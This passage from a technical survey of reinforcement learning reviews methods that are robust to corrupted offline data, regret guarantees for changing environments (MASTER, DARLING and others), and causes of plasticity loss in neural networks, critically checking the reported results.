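Robust IQL got worse in four of its twelve settings, although Xu and Chen call the improvement consistent. Nearly half of IQL's gain under adversarial corruption came from one setting, mixed corruption on Hopper, where the score rose from 16 to 55 with a standard deviation of 28. With only three random seeds per setting, the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

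### Continuing to learn online

An agent that can act in the environment after offline training may be able to correct what it learned from false data. *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 30% corruption offline and 50% online. The agent observed the true environment while acting, but some of the records it stored for training were false.

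They found that corruption gives the policy heavy tails, meaning the policy gives small probabilities to many bad actions. Robust IQL's policy had even heavier tails than IQL's. Heavy tails do little harm in offline tests, where the agent takes its most probable action, but an exploring agent samples from the whole policy and so sometimes takes the bad actions.

Their method builds on policy expansion, which freezes the offline policy and trains a second one beside it. At each step, both policies propose an action, and the agent tends to choose the one with the higher Q-value. Robust policy expansion (RPEX) adds another term to each action's score:

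κ · (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / π(a | s)

With κ = 0.1, an action whose value is 1 below that of the state gets −0.2 if its policy gives it a probability of 50%, but −10 if the probability is 1%. Actions that are both unlikely and bad therefore almost disappear. The method limits large positive terms so that an overrated rare action does not dominate. (The total score can be negative, so an implementation needs a rule for converting it into a probability.)

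Robust IQL scored 58.4 after offline training. Continuing to train it online without changing the method lowered its score to 54.9. Ordinary policy expansion raised the score to 66.6, and RPEX raised it to 75.2. False states were again the hardest to handle, and even with RPEX, online learning lowered the score from 78.3 to 73.1 on Hopper and from 32.2 to 30.5 on Walker2d.

### Which gains other researchers reproduced

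Scores from different papers are often not comparable, because the amount of data, how it is stored and the training time differ. But three papers report scores for IQL and Robust IQL trained on the same medium-replay datasets with random noise in 30% of the states. The table gives the averages over the three robots.

| Source | IQL | Robust IQL |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 33.5 | 39.4 |
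| He and colleagues | 35.3 | 43.4 |
| Xu and Chen | 34.7 | 33.5 |

Robust IQL's advantage under this kind of corruption is therefore doubtful. Its scores on Hopper alone were 62.4, 78.3 and 44.1, so a difference of a few points on a single robot is weak evidence.

The much larger gain on false next states did hold up when He and colleagues measured it. The score rose from 17.6 to 55.5, almost the same as the original rise from 18.6 to 57.6. Their averages over all four elements were 44.5 for IQL and 58.4 for Robust IQL, also close to the original 43.6 and 60.0.

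There is less independent evidence for Robust Decision Transformer and for ADG, which uses diffusion models. Jiawei Xu and Rui Yang co-wrote the papers on both methods and on Robust IQL. For false states, *ADG* reports the same scores for Robust IQL and both transformers before repair as the earlier transformer paper, so its scores do not add a second measurement.

### Problems with the tests

**Tuning.** Yang and colleagues searched 24 combinations of settings for Robust IQL and list a separate choice for each combination of robot, corrupted element and type of attack. They kept IQL's settings fixed. They do not state how they chose the settings for Robust IQL. If they picked those with the highest returns in the clean environment, some of its advantage is luck. For example, if all 24 combinations were equally good and their measured averages varied with a standard deviation of 4 points,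 the best would appear about 8 points better than it was. Robust IQL led IQL by 16 points under random corruption and 23 under adversarial corruption, so luck of this size would not explain the whole lead.

Someone who has only a corrupted dataset could not tune this way. They also may not know which element is false, and some of the methods require that knowledge. Robust Decision Transformer corrects actions only in the tests with false actions, and rewards only in those with false rewards. Xu and Chen chose ρ separately for each robot and for random and adversarial corruption, with values from 0.1 to 1. In all their main tests, He and colleagues used the same κ, which is closer to what a user could do.

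None of the adversarial attacks on Robust IQL or Robust Decision Transformer was tailored to the defence. An attacker who knew how Robust Decision Transformer weights records could exploit it. Suppose a dataset contains 100 records of some situation, and the attacker replaces the action in 70 of them with the same wrong one. A network trained on these records will predict something close to the wrong action, so the 30 correct records will have larger errors. Robust Decision Transformer would then give the correct records less weight and might overwrite them. An attacker able to corrupt 30% of the dataset could do this in about two fifths of all situations.

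Most of the evidence comes from the HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Hopper tasks, but the methods have also had some success on others. In mazes where the agent gets a reward only at the goal, Robust IQL averaged 34.5 with 20% corruption, compared with 19.4 for IQL. Robust Decision Transformer did best on average in simulations of financial trading and electricity storage. In all these tests, however, the researchers added the errors themselves, and real mistakes by sensors or annotators may follow different patterns.

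The results for false rewards should also be compared with the zero-reward baseline described earlier. Robust IQL scored 84.8 on Hopper when 30% of the rewards were random, but ATAC scored 65.7 on Hopper's medium-replay data with every reward set to zero.

No theorem explains the measured returns of these methods. The two results of Yang and colleagues, on IQL's imitation step and on the Huber loss, depend on the restrictive assumptions described earlier. Yang, Wang and colleagues bound the difference between the value distributions that TRACER learns from clean and from corrupted data. *ADG* proves, for the training of its detector, that adding enough noise makes true and false records arbitrarily similar, but it assumes that a diffusion model can then learn from them effectively. The selection rule of He and colleagues provably maximises an objective that includes the agent's own Q-estimates.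 If false data have distorted those estimates, maximising the objective does not guarantee a good return.

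## Do guarantees for changing environments hold at realistic scales?

In a changing environment, an agent has to work out which of its old data still apply. For small problems, theorists know almost exactly how fast the unavoidable loss grows with the amount of change. But some of the bounds have such large constants that they guarantee nothing in any feasible run.

### Three ways to forget

Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2026), in *DARLING*, sort the existing methods into three groups:

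- **Windows and discounts.** The agent learns only from the last W rounds, or gives older data less weight.
- **Scheduled restarts.** The agent throws everything away every W rounds and starts again.
- **Restarts on detection.** The agent keeps all its data until a statistical test indicates a change.

A round is one choice of policy, so it lasts a whole episode in episodic RL and a single action in a bandit. The first two groups require a choice of W, and the best value depends on how much the environment will change.

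Cheung and colleagues found that windows are also riskier in RL than in bandits. Suppose a room has two buttons. Button a opens the door during the first half of the window, and button b opens it during the second half. If the agent pressed only b in the first half and only a in the second, its window contains no record of the door opening, although one of the buttons worked at every moment. From these records, the agent may estimate that it can't leave. Cheung and colleagues prove that the estimated time to get from one state to another can grow as large as the window. They widen the confidence interval around the transition probabilities so that an optimistic agent still tries to open the door. The resulting dynamic regret is of order Δ^(1/4)T^(3/4), where T is the number of steps and Δ is the variation budget.

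RestartQ-UCB, from *Model-Free Non-Stationary RL* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), avoids this problem by not estimating transition probabilities. It runs optimistic Q-learning and restarts it on a fixed schedule. Its regret grows as Δ^(1/3)T^(2/3), the best possible rate.

### How long to keep data

The exponents 1/3 and 2/3 come from a trade-off between using stale data and having too little data. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent restarts every W rounds.

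In an unchanging environment, a good algorithm has a regret of about √W after W rounds. There are T/W blocks, so learning from scratch in each of them costs T/√W in total. If the environment also changes by Δ_b within a block, data from the start of the block can mislead the agent by about Δ_b in each later round, which costs up to WΔ_b. Over all blocks, this adds up to WΔ. The total is

T/√W + WΔ

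The two terms are equal when W = (T/Δ)^(2/3), which makes their total 2Δ^(1/3)T^(2/3). The table shows the trade-off for a million rounds and Δ = 1.

| Rounds between restarts | Cost of relearning | Cost of stale data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100,000 | 100 | 100,100 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| 1,000,000 (never) | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | Trivial |

No algorithm can improve on this rate in general. In W rounds, an agent cannot reliably tell apart two actions whose average rewards differ by less than about 1/√W. So if the environment changes which action is better every W rounds, shifting average rewards by about 1/√W each time, the agent incurs a regret of about √W per block. The T/W changes add up to T/W^(3/2). Setting this total equal to Δ gives the same W as before and a regret of Δ^(1/3)T^(2/3). Mao and colleagues prove a lower bound of this kind for RL by giving the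 agent a new hard problem in each block, where nothing it has learned so far helps. For episodes of H steps, their upper and lower bounds differ only by a factor of H^(1/3) and logarithms.

If the environment keeps changing at a steady rate, Δ grows in proportion to T and so does the regret. Suppose it changes by 0.001 in every round. The best W is 0.001^(−2/3) = 100 however long the run lasts, so the agent never has more than about 100 useful rounds of data and keeps losing about 1/√100 = 0.1 per round. Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024) point out in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* that under gradual change, the average loss can shrink to zero only if the environment settles down fast enough.

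That is the worst case over all environments that change at a given rate. An agent may do better if the changes follow a pattern. In *Optimal Regret Bounds via Low-Rank Structured Variation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*, Dam assumes that a few underlying factors drive most of the changes, as when rain slows traffic on every road at once. The regret from tracking those factors then grows only as √T. But the bound also has terms proportional to the variation budgets, so it doesn't rule out linear regret under steady change either.

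When changes are abrupt, an agent can do better by restarting at each change than by restarting on a schedule. Suppose the environment stays fixed within each of L stretches. With scheduled restarts, each change spoils at most one block, so stale data adds about WL to the regret, and the best total is of order L^(1/3)T^(2/3). An agent that restarted exactly at each change would have a regret of √(T/L) per stretch, or √(LT) in total. For ten stretches in a million rounds, that is about 3,200 instead of 21,500. Wei and Luo note that earlier methods with fixed windows, discounts or restart periods achieved at best the L^(1/3)T^(2/3) rate, even when L was known.

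### MASTER: copies at many time scales

An agent has to detect a change to restart at the right moment, and optimism makes some changes hard to detect. Suppose that going left gives a reward of 0.6 and going right gives 0.4. An optimistic agent soon goes right only rarely. If the reward for going right later rises to 0.9, the agent's data will hardly reflect it.

Wei and Luo's algorithm, MASTER, deals with this by running extra copies of a base algorithm that start with no memory. It divides time into blocks that double in length, starting with one round. One copy covers the whole block, and shorter copies start at random times within it. For example, a block of 1,024 rounds has 64 slots of 16 rounds, and each slot gets its own copy with probability √(16/1,024) = 1/8. The shortest copy that covers the current round chooses the policy and learns from the result, while the others pause.

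Each copy also reports an optimistic estimate of the best available reward. As long as nothing changes, these estimates should stay above what any policy really earns, and the rewards should gradually catch up with them. MASTER restarts everything if either of two tests fails:

1. When a copy finishes, its average reward should not be far above the lowest optimistic estimate so far in the block. If it is, some policy has become better.
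2. The average reward since the start of the block should not be far below the average optimistic estimate. If it is, the policies that used to be good have become worse.

In the example, a new copy tries both directions and learns that the reward for going right is now 0.9. The copy's reward is then well above the old estimate of about 0.6, so the first test detects the change. Short copies detect large changes quickly, while long copies detect small changes, which the agent has time to find.

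Wei and Luo prove that the dynamic regret is of the order of the smaller of √(LT) and Δ^(1/3)T^(2/3) + √T, even if the agent doesn't know L or Δ. The result holds for bandits and for tabular and linear episodic problems. Without episodes, the agent must either know how long it can take to get from one state to another or incur extra regret of order T^(3/4).

The tests compare rewards with the base algorithm's regret bound, so they cannot be used with the usual deep agents, which have no such bound.

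### A test that cannot fail before a billion rounds

Both tests leave a margin so that chance alone rarely causes a restart. In the first test, the margin for a copy of length n is at least

54 · (log₂T + 1) · ln(T/δ) / √n

where δ is the accepted failure probability. For T = 1,000,000, this is more than 15 even for a copy that runs the whole time. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so an average reward can never exceed an estimate by more than 1, and the test can't detect anything.

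From this, Gerogiannis and colleagues calculate that MASTER's detection can work only if T is at least 1.24 billion, assuming the largest possible change and the most lenient δ. With the functions that Wei and Luo suggest for bandits, even a problem with two actions needs 143 billion rounds. If the compared quantities differ by at most 0.1, the minimum rises to about 313 billion. (The second test's margin is a third as large, so by the same arithmetic it could first be exceeded at about 80 million rounds. The 1.24 billion figure therefore applies only to the first test.) In episodic RL, these numbers all refer to episodes, not steps.

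The regret bound has the same problem. With its constants and logarithms, it is at least

24 · (log₂T + 1) · ln T · √T · (1 + 15 ln T)

For T = 1,000,000, the bound is about 1.4 billion, although no agent can lose more than a million. The bound exceeds T until T reaches about 4 × 10¹⁴. A simulator running a million episodes per second would take almost 13 years to complete that many.

Gerogiannis and colleagues also ran MASTER, because an algorithm can perform well even when its bound is loose. They used bandit problems with five actions and up to 100,000 rounds, and repeated each experiment 4,000 times. In runs of 100,000 rounds, MASTER detected no changes in any setting, whether there were ten changes or more than 3,000. Its regret was close to that of an ordinary bandit algorithm that restarted at random in 5% of rounds.

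Standard change detectors did much better on the same problems. One signalled 8.3 changes on average when there were ten large changes, and 1.2 when there were ten very small ones. Agents that restarted on these signals consistently had less regret than MASTER. So 100,000 rounds can be enough to detect change in a bandit, and the problem is MASTER's wide margins. Smaller constants might fix that, but they would need a new proof.

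### DARLING: testing rewards and transitions directly

MASTER looks for change indirectly, by checking whether the base algorithm still performs as its theory predicts. DARLING, which the same group published in April 2026, tests the rewards and transitions themselves. It runs one copy of a base algorithm and occasionally inserts a probing episode:

1. When the agent reaches a state on a list of probe states, it picks one of that state's probe actions at random. Elsewhere, it follows the base algorithm.
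2. It stores the reward and the features of the next state. There is a separate history for each probe state, action and step of the episode.
3. For each history, a detector compares the average before every possible dividing point with the average after it. If two averages differ by too much, the agent erases its data and restarts the base algorithm.

The base algorithm does not learn from probing episodes. Its guarantee assumes that it chooses its own actions, and random probes could invalidate that.

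Gerogiannis and colleagues prove that DARLING needs no knowledge of the number or size of the changes. They also prove the first lower bounds for episodic problems with abrupt changes, which DARLING matches up to logarithmic factors. The table compares three bounds, leaving out constants and logarithms, for 50 states (S), 4 actions (A), a million episodes (T) of 10 steps (H), ten stretches without change (L) and a variation budget of 10 (Δ). No agent can lose more than 10 million in reward in this setting.

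| Algorithm | What it must know about the changes | Regret | Share of the largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| RestartQ-UCB | Δ | (SAΔ)^(1/3) · H^(5/3) · T^(2/3) | 58% |
| MASTER | Nothing | √(SAH⁵LT) | 141% (trivial) |
| DARLING | Nothing | √(SAH³LT) | 14% |

DARLING's bound is clearly the best of the three, but multiplying it by ln T (about 14 here) would make it trivial too.

The theorem also requires that, under random probing, the agent reach every probe state with at least some fixed probability, before and after each change. The changes must be far enough apart for the agent to collect enough samples for every history on both sides of each change.

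The spacing condition is hard to meet at this scale. In the theorem, the share of probing episodes before the first restart is √(dH)/(2√T ln²T), where d is the number of features, 200 in this tabular example. About one episode in 8,500 is therefore a probe, or fewer than 120 in a million. At ten steps each, these provide about 1,200 samples to cover 2,000 combinations of state, action and step. Under a standard version of the detector, detecting a rise in a yes-or-no reward from 50% to 90% takes about 70 samples before the change and 70 after it. Probing becomes more frequent after each restart, but the agent must detect a change before it can restart for the first time.

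Gerogiannis and colleagues acknowledge that almost all of their experiments violate these conditions. They used two "combination lock" problems, in which only a rare sequence of actions leads to the reward. Each run lasted 50,000 episodes and had either abrupt changes (up to 659 on average) or gradual drift. DARLING collected the most reward in every setting with abrupt changes. On the tabular problem with drift, it beat even RestartQ-UCB, which had been given information about the changes. It also ran about three times as fast as MASTER.

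These results are encouraging, but the theorem cannot explain them. Part of DARLING's lead may also come from its base algorithms, which are newer than those for which Wei and Luo proved their bounds.

### What probing would require with learned features

In a linear MDP, the agent needs to probe only d state–action pairs whose known features are linearly independent, because any change in the rewards shows up in at least one of them. If the probes leave out a direction, the agent cannot detect a change along it, however many samples it collects.

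A deep agent learns its features, so it may have dropped one that used to be irrelevant. If it has learned to ignore colour and the reward then starts to depend on colour, probes chosen to cover the learned features may not include objects of different colours.

The histories would also stop being comparable. DARLING detects changed transitions by averaging the features of the next state, and those features shift with every update of the network, so the detector would raise an alarm even if the environment had stayed the same. One could compute the features from a frozen copy of the network, but that copy would lack anything the agent learned later.

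Each history also belongs to one exact state. A robot with continuous joint angles never returns to exactly the same state, so it would have to group similar states together. A change in how often it visited different parts of a group could then look like a change in the environment. Gerogiannis and colleagues leave continuous state spaces to future work.

The number of histories also grows quickly. With 256 features, 4 actions and 10 steps, there are up to 2,560 reward histories. Each probe also needs one history for every combination of feature and action, which adds 2.6 million transition histories. With more histories, each test has to be stricter to avoid false alarms.

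### When other agents cause the change

So far, the benchmark has been the best policy at each moment. A weaker goal is to match the best fixed policy, however the environment changes. This is possible in a bandit, but in RL it can take exponentially long, because an opponent who controls the changes can hide whether the agent is making progress.

Suppose an agent plays a game with a secret sequence of 20 moves, each left or right. It gets a reward of 1 if it plays the whole sequence correctly and 0 otherwise. At every step it sees a red or green light. If green always means "correct so far", the agent notices each mistake immediately and finds the sequence within 21 episodes.

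Now suppose that an opponent decides by coin flip, separately for every step of every episode, which colour means "correct so far". Each episode is still an ordinary MDP with two states per step. The fixed policy that plays the secret sequence, whatever the lights show, still earns 1 every time. But the lights are now random and contain no information about the agent's progress. The agent can only try whole sequences until one earns the reward, and there are 2²⁰ sequences, about a million. With 50 moves, there would be about 10¹⁵.

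This is consistent with the bounds on dynamic regret. The transition probabilities change almost completely from one episode to the next, so the variation budget grows in proportion to T and the bounds are trivial.

Several restrictions make the problem manageable again:

- **Only the rewards change.** Wei and Luo refer to a long line of work on arbitrary rewards with fixed transitions. In the game, fixed transitions would mean fixed colours. Most of these results compare the agent with the best fixed policy only.
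- **The opponent's choices become visible.** If the agent learned after each episode what the colours had meant, it could work out where it went wrong.
- **The opponent changes slowly.** Mao and colleagues apply RestartQ-UCB to this case, in which the agent doesn't need to see the opponent's actions.
- **The opponent changes rarely.** If it switches between a few fixed strategies, L is small, and the bounds for abrupt changes apply.

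Whether an opponent changes slowly enough for the guarantee to be useful depends on whether its changes shrink over time. The transition probabilities that the agent faces in a state change by at most as much as the opponent's action probabilities there. Over a million episodes, an opponent that changes its action probabilities by 1/t in episode t uses up a variation budget of only about 14 per step of the episode. One that changes them by 0.01 in every episode uses up 10,000, and the bound on the agent's regret then grows linearly with the number of episodes.

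Wei and Luo assume that all changes to the environment are fixed in advance. An opponent that learns violates this assumption, even if it and the agent both learn slowly, because it reacts to what the agent does.

### Forecasting the next environment

A few methods for simulated robots start from a regret analysis and then replace its tables or simple models with neural networks. *Tempo Adaptation in Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Ding and colleagues, 2023) starts from the fact that the world keeps changing while the agent trains. Suppose a robot has ten seconds to learn to reach a moving target, and each policy update takes one second. It can observe the target ten times, with one update after each observation, or four times, with three updates between observations. With the first schedule it can predict the target better, but with the second it learns a better policy for the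 target it predicts.

The ProST framework forecasts the environment in the next episode and trains the policy on that forecast. For the tabular version, the dynamic regret is at most the sum of a forecasting error and an optimisation error. Longer training between episodes increases the forecasting error and reduces the optimisation error, so ProST uses the training time that minimises their sum. As in the general theory, the average regret goes to zero only if the environment's total change grows more slowly than the number of episodes.

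The deep version, ProST-G, uses a standard time-series model for the forecast, an ensemble of neural networks to predict transitions, and a deep actor-critic algorithm for the policy. No regret bound covers this combination. ProST-G also assumes that a single parameter describes everything that changes and that the agent observes this parameter with some noise.

In the experiments, the direction in which the robot should move followed a sine wave, at five speeds of change. On the Swimmer task, ProST-G's average return ranged from 0.57 to 2.81, while none of the four other methods exceeded 0.20. On HalfCheetah, it beat the best alternative at the slowest speed (−19.7 against −24.9) and practically tied with it at the fastest. On Hopper, it had the lowest return at the slowest speed (92.8 against 98.4 for the best method) and the highest at the three fastest. Lee and colleagues write that ProST-G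 consistently beat three of the four other methods in these experiments, but the Hopper results at the two slowest speeds do not fit this claim.

The theory's qualitative prediction that more training is not always better did hold. Of five training times, the second longest worked about best.

### Confident models of an outdated robot

*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics* (Iten, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proves a regret bound that applies directly to continuous states and actions. The agent uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives predictions with uncertainties, to learn how the system moves. The uncertainty depends on how much data the agent has near a given state and action, but not on how old that data is. If a motor has weakened since the agent collected its data, the model's predictions can therefore be wrong even where its uncertainty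 is low.

They restrict the data to p episodes, through either a sliding window or regular resets. Over N episodes, the dynamic regret is then of order

N · √(γ³/p) + γ · p^(3/2) · P

where P is the variation budget and γ measures how much the agent can learn about the system from p episodes. As before, the first term is the cost of too little data and the second the cost of stale data. The second now grows as p^(3/2) instead of p, because the bound allows drift to distort the model more when the model combines more old data. If we ignore γ, the best p is √(N/P), and the regret is of order P^(1/4)N^(3/4), the same rate as for the sliding windows of Cheung and colleagues.

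The factor γ makes the bound far too loose for a real robot. One example is a system with three state coordinates and one control, episodes of 200 steps with rewards of at most 1, and p = 10. An episode can lose at most 200, so the first term is informative only if γ is below about 74. For a common smooth kernel, the usual bound on γ is the fifth power of the logarithm of the number of data points, which is about 25,000 for 2,000 points, again leaving out constants.

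Gaussian processes are also too slow for large problems, because their computation grows with the cube of the number of data points. Iten and colleagues therefore use an ensemble of neural networks in most of their experiments. They keep the windows and resets, but they tune p by hand and set the weight on exploration with an automatic rule instead of the theorem's formula. They also partly reset the network weights periodically.

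They tested these agents on a pendulum, HalfCheetah and Hopper while the motors gradually lost strength. An otherwise similar agent that kept all its data did equally well until the decline began, then accumulated much more regret. They also ran the version with resets on a real remote-controlled car, which had to turn and park. With full throttle available, the best way to do this is to slide into place. After 14 episodes, they began to reduce the maximum throttle, until only ordinary parking would work. By episode 30, the agent with resets could park the car, but the one that kept all its data could not.

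The comparison supports the main point of the theory, that old data can do harm even if they were accurate when collected. It doesn't separate the effect of discarding data from that of resetting the weights, because the agent that kept its data also never reset its weights. The motors also weakened smoothly towards a fixed minimum, which keeps the variation budget small. Iten and colleagues leave sudden and cyclical changes to future work, along with a way for the agent to choose p from its own data.

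## Why do neural networks learn worse as their data change?

The regret bounds for changing environments assume that an agent learns as well after its hundredth restart as after its first. Its regret over the W rounds following each restart is about √W. This holds for an agent that stores its estimates in a table, because replacing an old number with a new one is equally easy at any point in training. But a neural network that keeps training after a change starts from weights that fit the old data. It may learn the new data more slowly than a new network would, or fail to learn them at all.

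*Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (Lyle, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) says a network has lost plasticity if it can't optimise its objective as effectively as a randomly initialised one. Losing plasticity differs from forgetting, which means doing badly on old data. *FIRE* (2026) notes that linear networks do not lose plasticity, so the theory of linear agents did not need to account for it.

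### Changing data in a fixed environment

Even in a fixed environment, a deep agent changes the states it visits and its Bellman targets as it learns. In *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-Stationarity*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026) treat each round of training as a new regression task that starts from the previous round's final weights.

Lyle and colleagues give an example in which only the targets change. An agent sees a random image and gets a reward of 1 for naming it correctly. Its answer doesn't affect which image comes next. With γ = 0.99, an agent that is always right has a value of about 100, so the targets rise from near 0 to near 100 during training. The network loses plasticity as the targets rise, even though the agent only needs to learn which answer is worth 1 more than the others.

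One experiment tested whether large targets alone could make networks worse at learning later data. Networks were trained on fixed random targets with a constant added, then on new random targets. The larger the constant, the worse they learned the new targets. The networks seem to represent the constant along one direction of their features, which then becomes much larger than all the others.

### Thousands of tasks in a row

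Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the problem systematically in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, first without reinforcement learning. They took 1,000 classes of images from ImageNet and paired them into tasks, such as telling cats from houses. Each task had 1,200 training images and 200 test images. They trained a convolutional network on the tasks in sequence, with 250 passes through each task's training images in batches of 100 (3,000 updates), and reset only its output layer between tasks. The tasks do not get harder over time, so a fall in accuracy means the network has become worse at learning.

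On early tasks, the network classified up to 88% of the test images correctly. By the 2,000th task, its accuracy had dropped to about that of a linear network or below at every step size tested. These results are averages over 30 runs.

They then trained PPO to make a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", walk forwards. Every 2 million steps, they changed the friction of the floor to a random value between 0.02 and 2. PPO did well until the first change and then got worse with each one. Even when the friction never changed, its average return over 30 runs rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the ant failed in every episode. Experiments on such robots usually stop at about 3 million steps, so they would miss the collapse.

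Part of the trouble came from Adam, the optimiser that PPO normally uses. Adam divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of its square. With the standard settings, each new gradient has a weight of 0.1 in the first average, but its square has a weight of only 0.001 in the second. If the gradients suddenly become much larger and stay large, the tenth update is about 6.5 times the normal size. Dohare and colleagues set both weights to 0.01, which prevents this overshoot. PPO then did much better, but its performance still declined after the first few changes of friction.

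The collapse on a fixed floor involved forgetting as well as loss of plasticity. The ant lost a gait it had already learned and then could not learn a good one again.

### What goes wrong inside the network

One cause is that units become inactive. If a ReLU unit's input is negative for all the data, its output and gradient are always 0, so its incoming weights stop changing. Lyle and colleagues saw many units become inactive just after a sudden change of task, when the network first has to unlearn confident but wrong predictions. The gradients are then large and tend to push a unit's input in the same direction for all the data. If the input becomes positive for all the data, the unit still learns but acts as a linear function, so the network can represent less.

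Growing weights are another cause. In some networks, normalisation layers make the output independent of the overall scale of the weights. If these weights double, a step of a given length changes their direction only half as much, and the gradient is also half as large. The effective step size of plain gradient descent therefore falls to a quarter, because it is the learning rate divided by the squared length of the weight vector (Lyle, Sokar and colleagues, 2025, *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*). Adam rescales the gradient, so its effective step size only halves. By contrast, *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes work linking large weights to larger gradients and a sharper loss, which can make training unstable.

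The features can also lose rank, so that many units carry nearly the same information. Dohare and colleagues measure this with the effective rank, which is the exponential of the entropy of the singular values, scaled to sum to 1. Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4, while one of 0.97 and three of 0.01 give about 1.2. Features that vary in only a few directions may be enough for the current task, but they are a poor starting point for learning the next one.

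Finally, a network can overfit to early data, which is called primacy bias. Many deep agents store their transitions in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it. If an agent draws one stored transition after every step for a million steps, it trains on the transition from step 1,000 about seven times on average, but on the one from step 500,000 about 0.7 times. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes an experiment by Nikishin and colleagues in which updating an agent too many times during its first 100 steps impaired it for hundreds of thousands of steps afterwards.

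None of these explains every case. In one test by Dohare and colleagues, dropout (randomly switching off units during training) worsened the loss of plasticity, although the number of dead units, the size of the weights and the effective rank were similar with and without it. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues wrote in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026) that the causal mechanisms of plasticity loss had still not been clearly identified. They found that the amount of randomness in PPO's actions significantly affects how much plasticity it loses.

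### Sudden and gradual change

The variation budgets in regret bounds measure the total change. For networks, how suddenly the change comes also matters. Lyle and colleagues trained networks to memorise random labels and then replaced between 1% and 100% of the labels at a time, making smaller replacements more often so that the total was the same. Replacing 1% at a time did very little harm, while replacing all the labels at once caused the steepest decline.

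Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, found the same when they blended old labels into new ones. A network's training accuracy on images of digits fell from 100% to chance after 50 tasks when the labels changed abruptly, but stayed nearly perfect with blending in steps of 2%.

They also prove that gradient descent can follow a task that changes in small enough steps. The proof assumes that each new loss function is the old one with its weights slightly transformed, so an equally good solution always exists nearby. Real changes do not guarantee this. Dohare and colleagues, however, found a loss of plasticity under slow change, in a problem where one input bit flipped at a time. Their network had only five hidden units and could not represent the true function, so it may have had no good solution to follow. All these tests used supervised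 learning, where the network's mistakes do not affect its later data.

### Kernels that lose rank and gradients that shrink

Wu and colleagues try to derive the loss of plasticity from the mathematics of optimisation. Their first mechanism concerns the neural tangent kernel. For two inputs x and x′, it is the dot product of the gradients of the network's output with respect to its weights:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

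This measures how much a small training step on x changes the output at x′. Over a whole dataset, these numbers form a matrix, and one step of gradient descent changes the predictions roughly in proportion to this matrix times the prediction errors.

Suppose there are two inputs, and the output should rise by 1 at the first and fall by 1 at the second. If the matrix has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, each prediction moves in the right direction. If all four entries are 1, the matrix has rank 1 instead of 2, and every step changes both outputs equally, so the two corrections cancel and the network learns nothing.

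A large enough network with random weights has a kernel of full rank with probability 1. Wu and colleagues point out that a deep agent loses this guarantee after the first round, because it starts each later round from trained weights. The rank may therefore fall. They don't prove that it does, but there is some evidence from measurements. Lyle and colleagues computed kernels for batches of 64 inputs and found similar damage, close to a loss of rank, in networks that had lost plasticity in different ways. In a model that is linear in fixed features, the gradients are the features themselves, so training can't change the kernel.

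The second mechanism is a theorem about the gradient at the start of each round. Suppose the agent keeps all its data and has exactly minimised its loss on the first k − 1 episodes. The gradient on those episodes is then 0. When episode k arrives, it makes up 1/k of the data, so

starting gradient = (1/k) · (gradient on the new episode) + (effect of moving targets)

A new episode has a weight of 1/10 after ten episodes and 1/1,000 after 1,000 episodes. Wu and colleagues argue that the resulting small gradients can leave the network stuck near saddle points, where the loss is flat but not at a minimum.

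The conclusion that the whole gradient shrinks as 1/k requires the second term to vanish. The derivation removes this term by setting the value after the end of an episode to 0. That works for the last step of the episode, where the target is just the reward, but at earlier steps the targets still depend on estimates that change. Real agents also never reach the exact minimum.

The factor of 1/k does not come from the network at all. A table that averages all its past data responds to new data just as slowly, which is why the algorithms of the previous section use windows and discounts. The remedy that Wu and colleagues propose, sample weight decay, is a discount too. The agent draws each stored transition with a probability proportional to

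max(w, 1 − age/T)

In the main robot experiments, T was 80,000 steps and the minimum weight w was 0.1. With a million transitions in the buffer, the newest is about 7.6 times as likely to be drawn as under uniform sampling. This advantage approaches a limit of 10 times as the buffer grows, so the influence of new data still falls as 1/k, though from a higher level.

On the Humanoid Run task, this remedy raised the average return of SAC, a deep actor-critic algorithm, from 190 to 229 over five runs. The standard deviation with the remedy was 37. All 25 tested combinations of T and w averaged between 202 and 242, so the benefit does not depend on finding one good setting. Across the paper's experiments, the gains ranged from 13.7% to 30.1%, and the largest came when the agent made five updates per step. An agent that favoured old transitions instead did worse than one that sampled uniformly.

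Two other discounts did worse than no discount, with an exponential one scoring 187 and a quadratic one 133. Wu and colleagues suggest that these reduced the weights too aggressively. But if age is counted in steps, their exponential formula reaches its minimum within three steps, which makes it almost the same as uniform sampling. The quadratic discount's poor result remains unexplained, because the linear discount did well even with T = 20,000, which reduces the weights faster than a quadratic discount with T = 80,000 would.

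### Noise and changing data together

Most of these experiments used clean data. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) added random noise to every observation or every action while training SAC for a million steps on three simulated robot tasks (walker-run, quadruped-run and humanoid-walk). They compared plain SAC with versions that used layer normalisation (rescaling each layer's signals to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1), full resets of the networks every 200,000 steps, or both. They ran each version with five seeds per setting.

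They also measured plasticity during training. They took the current Q-network, added a random offset to its output for each input, and trained the network for a fixed number of steps to fit the result. They defined plasticity as the share of the initial error that these steps removed. The offsets always had the same distribution, so the initial error stayed about the same and the measurements could be compared over time.

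The effect of noisy observations depended on the task:

- On quadruped-run, more noise led to more runs with low plasticity. Most runs that did no better than random actions had lost almost all of it.
- Humanoid-walk showed the same pattern more weakly. Many agents failed there with only a mild loss of plasticity.
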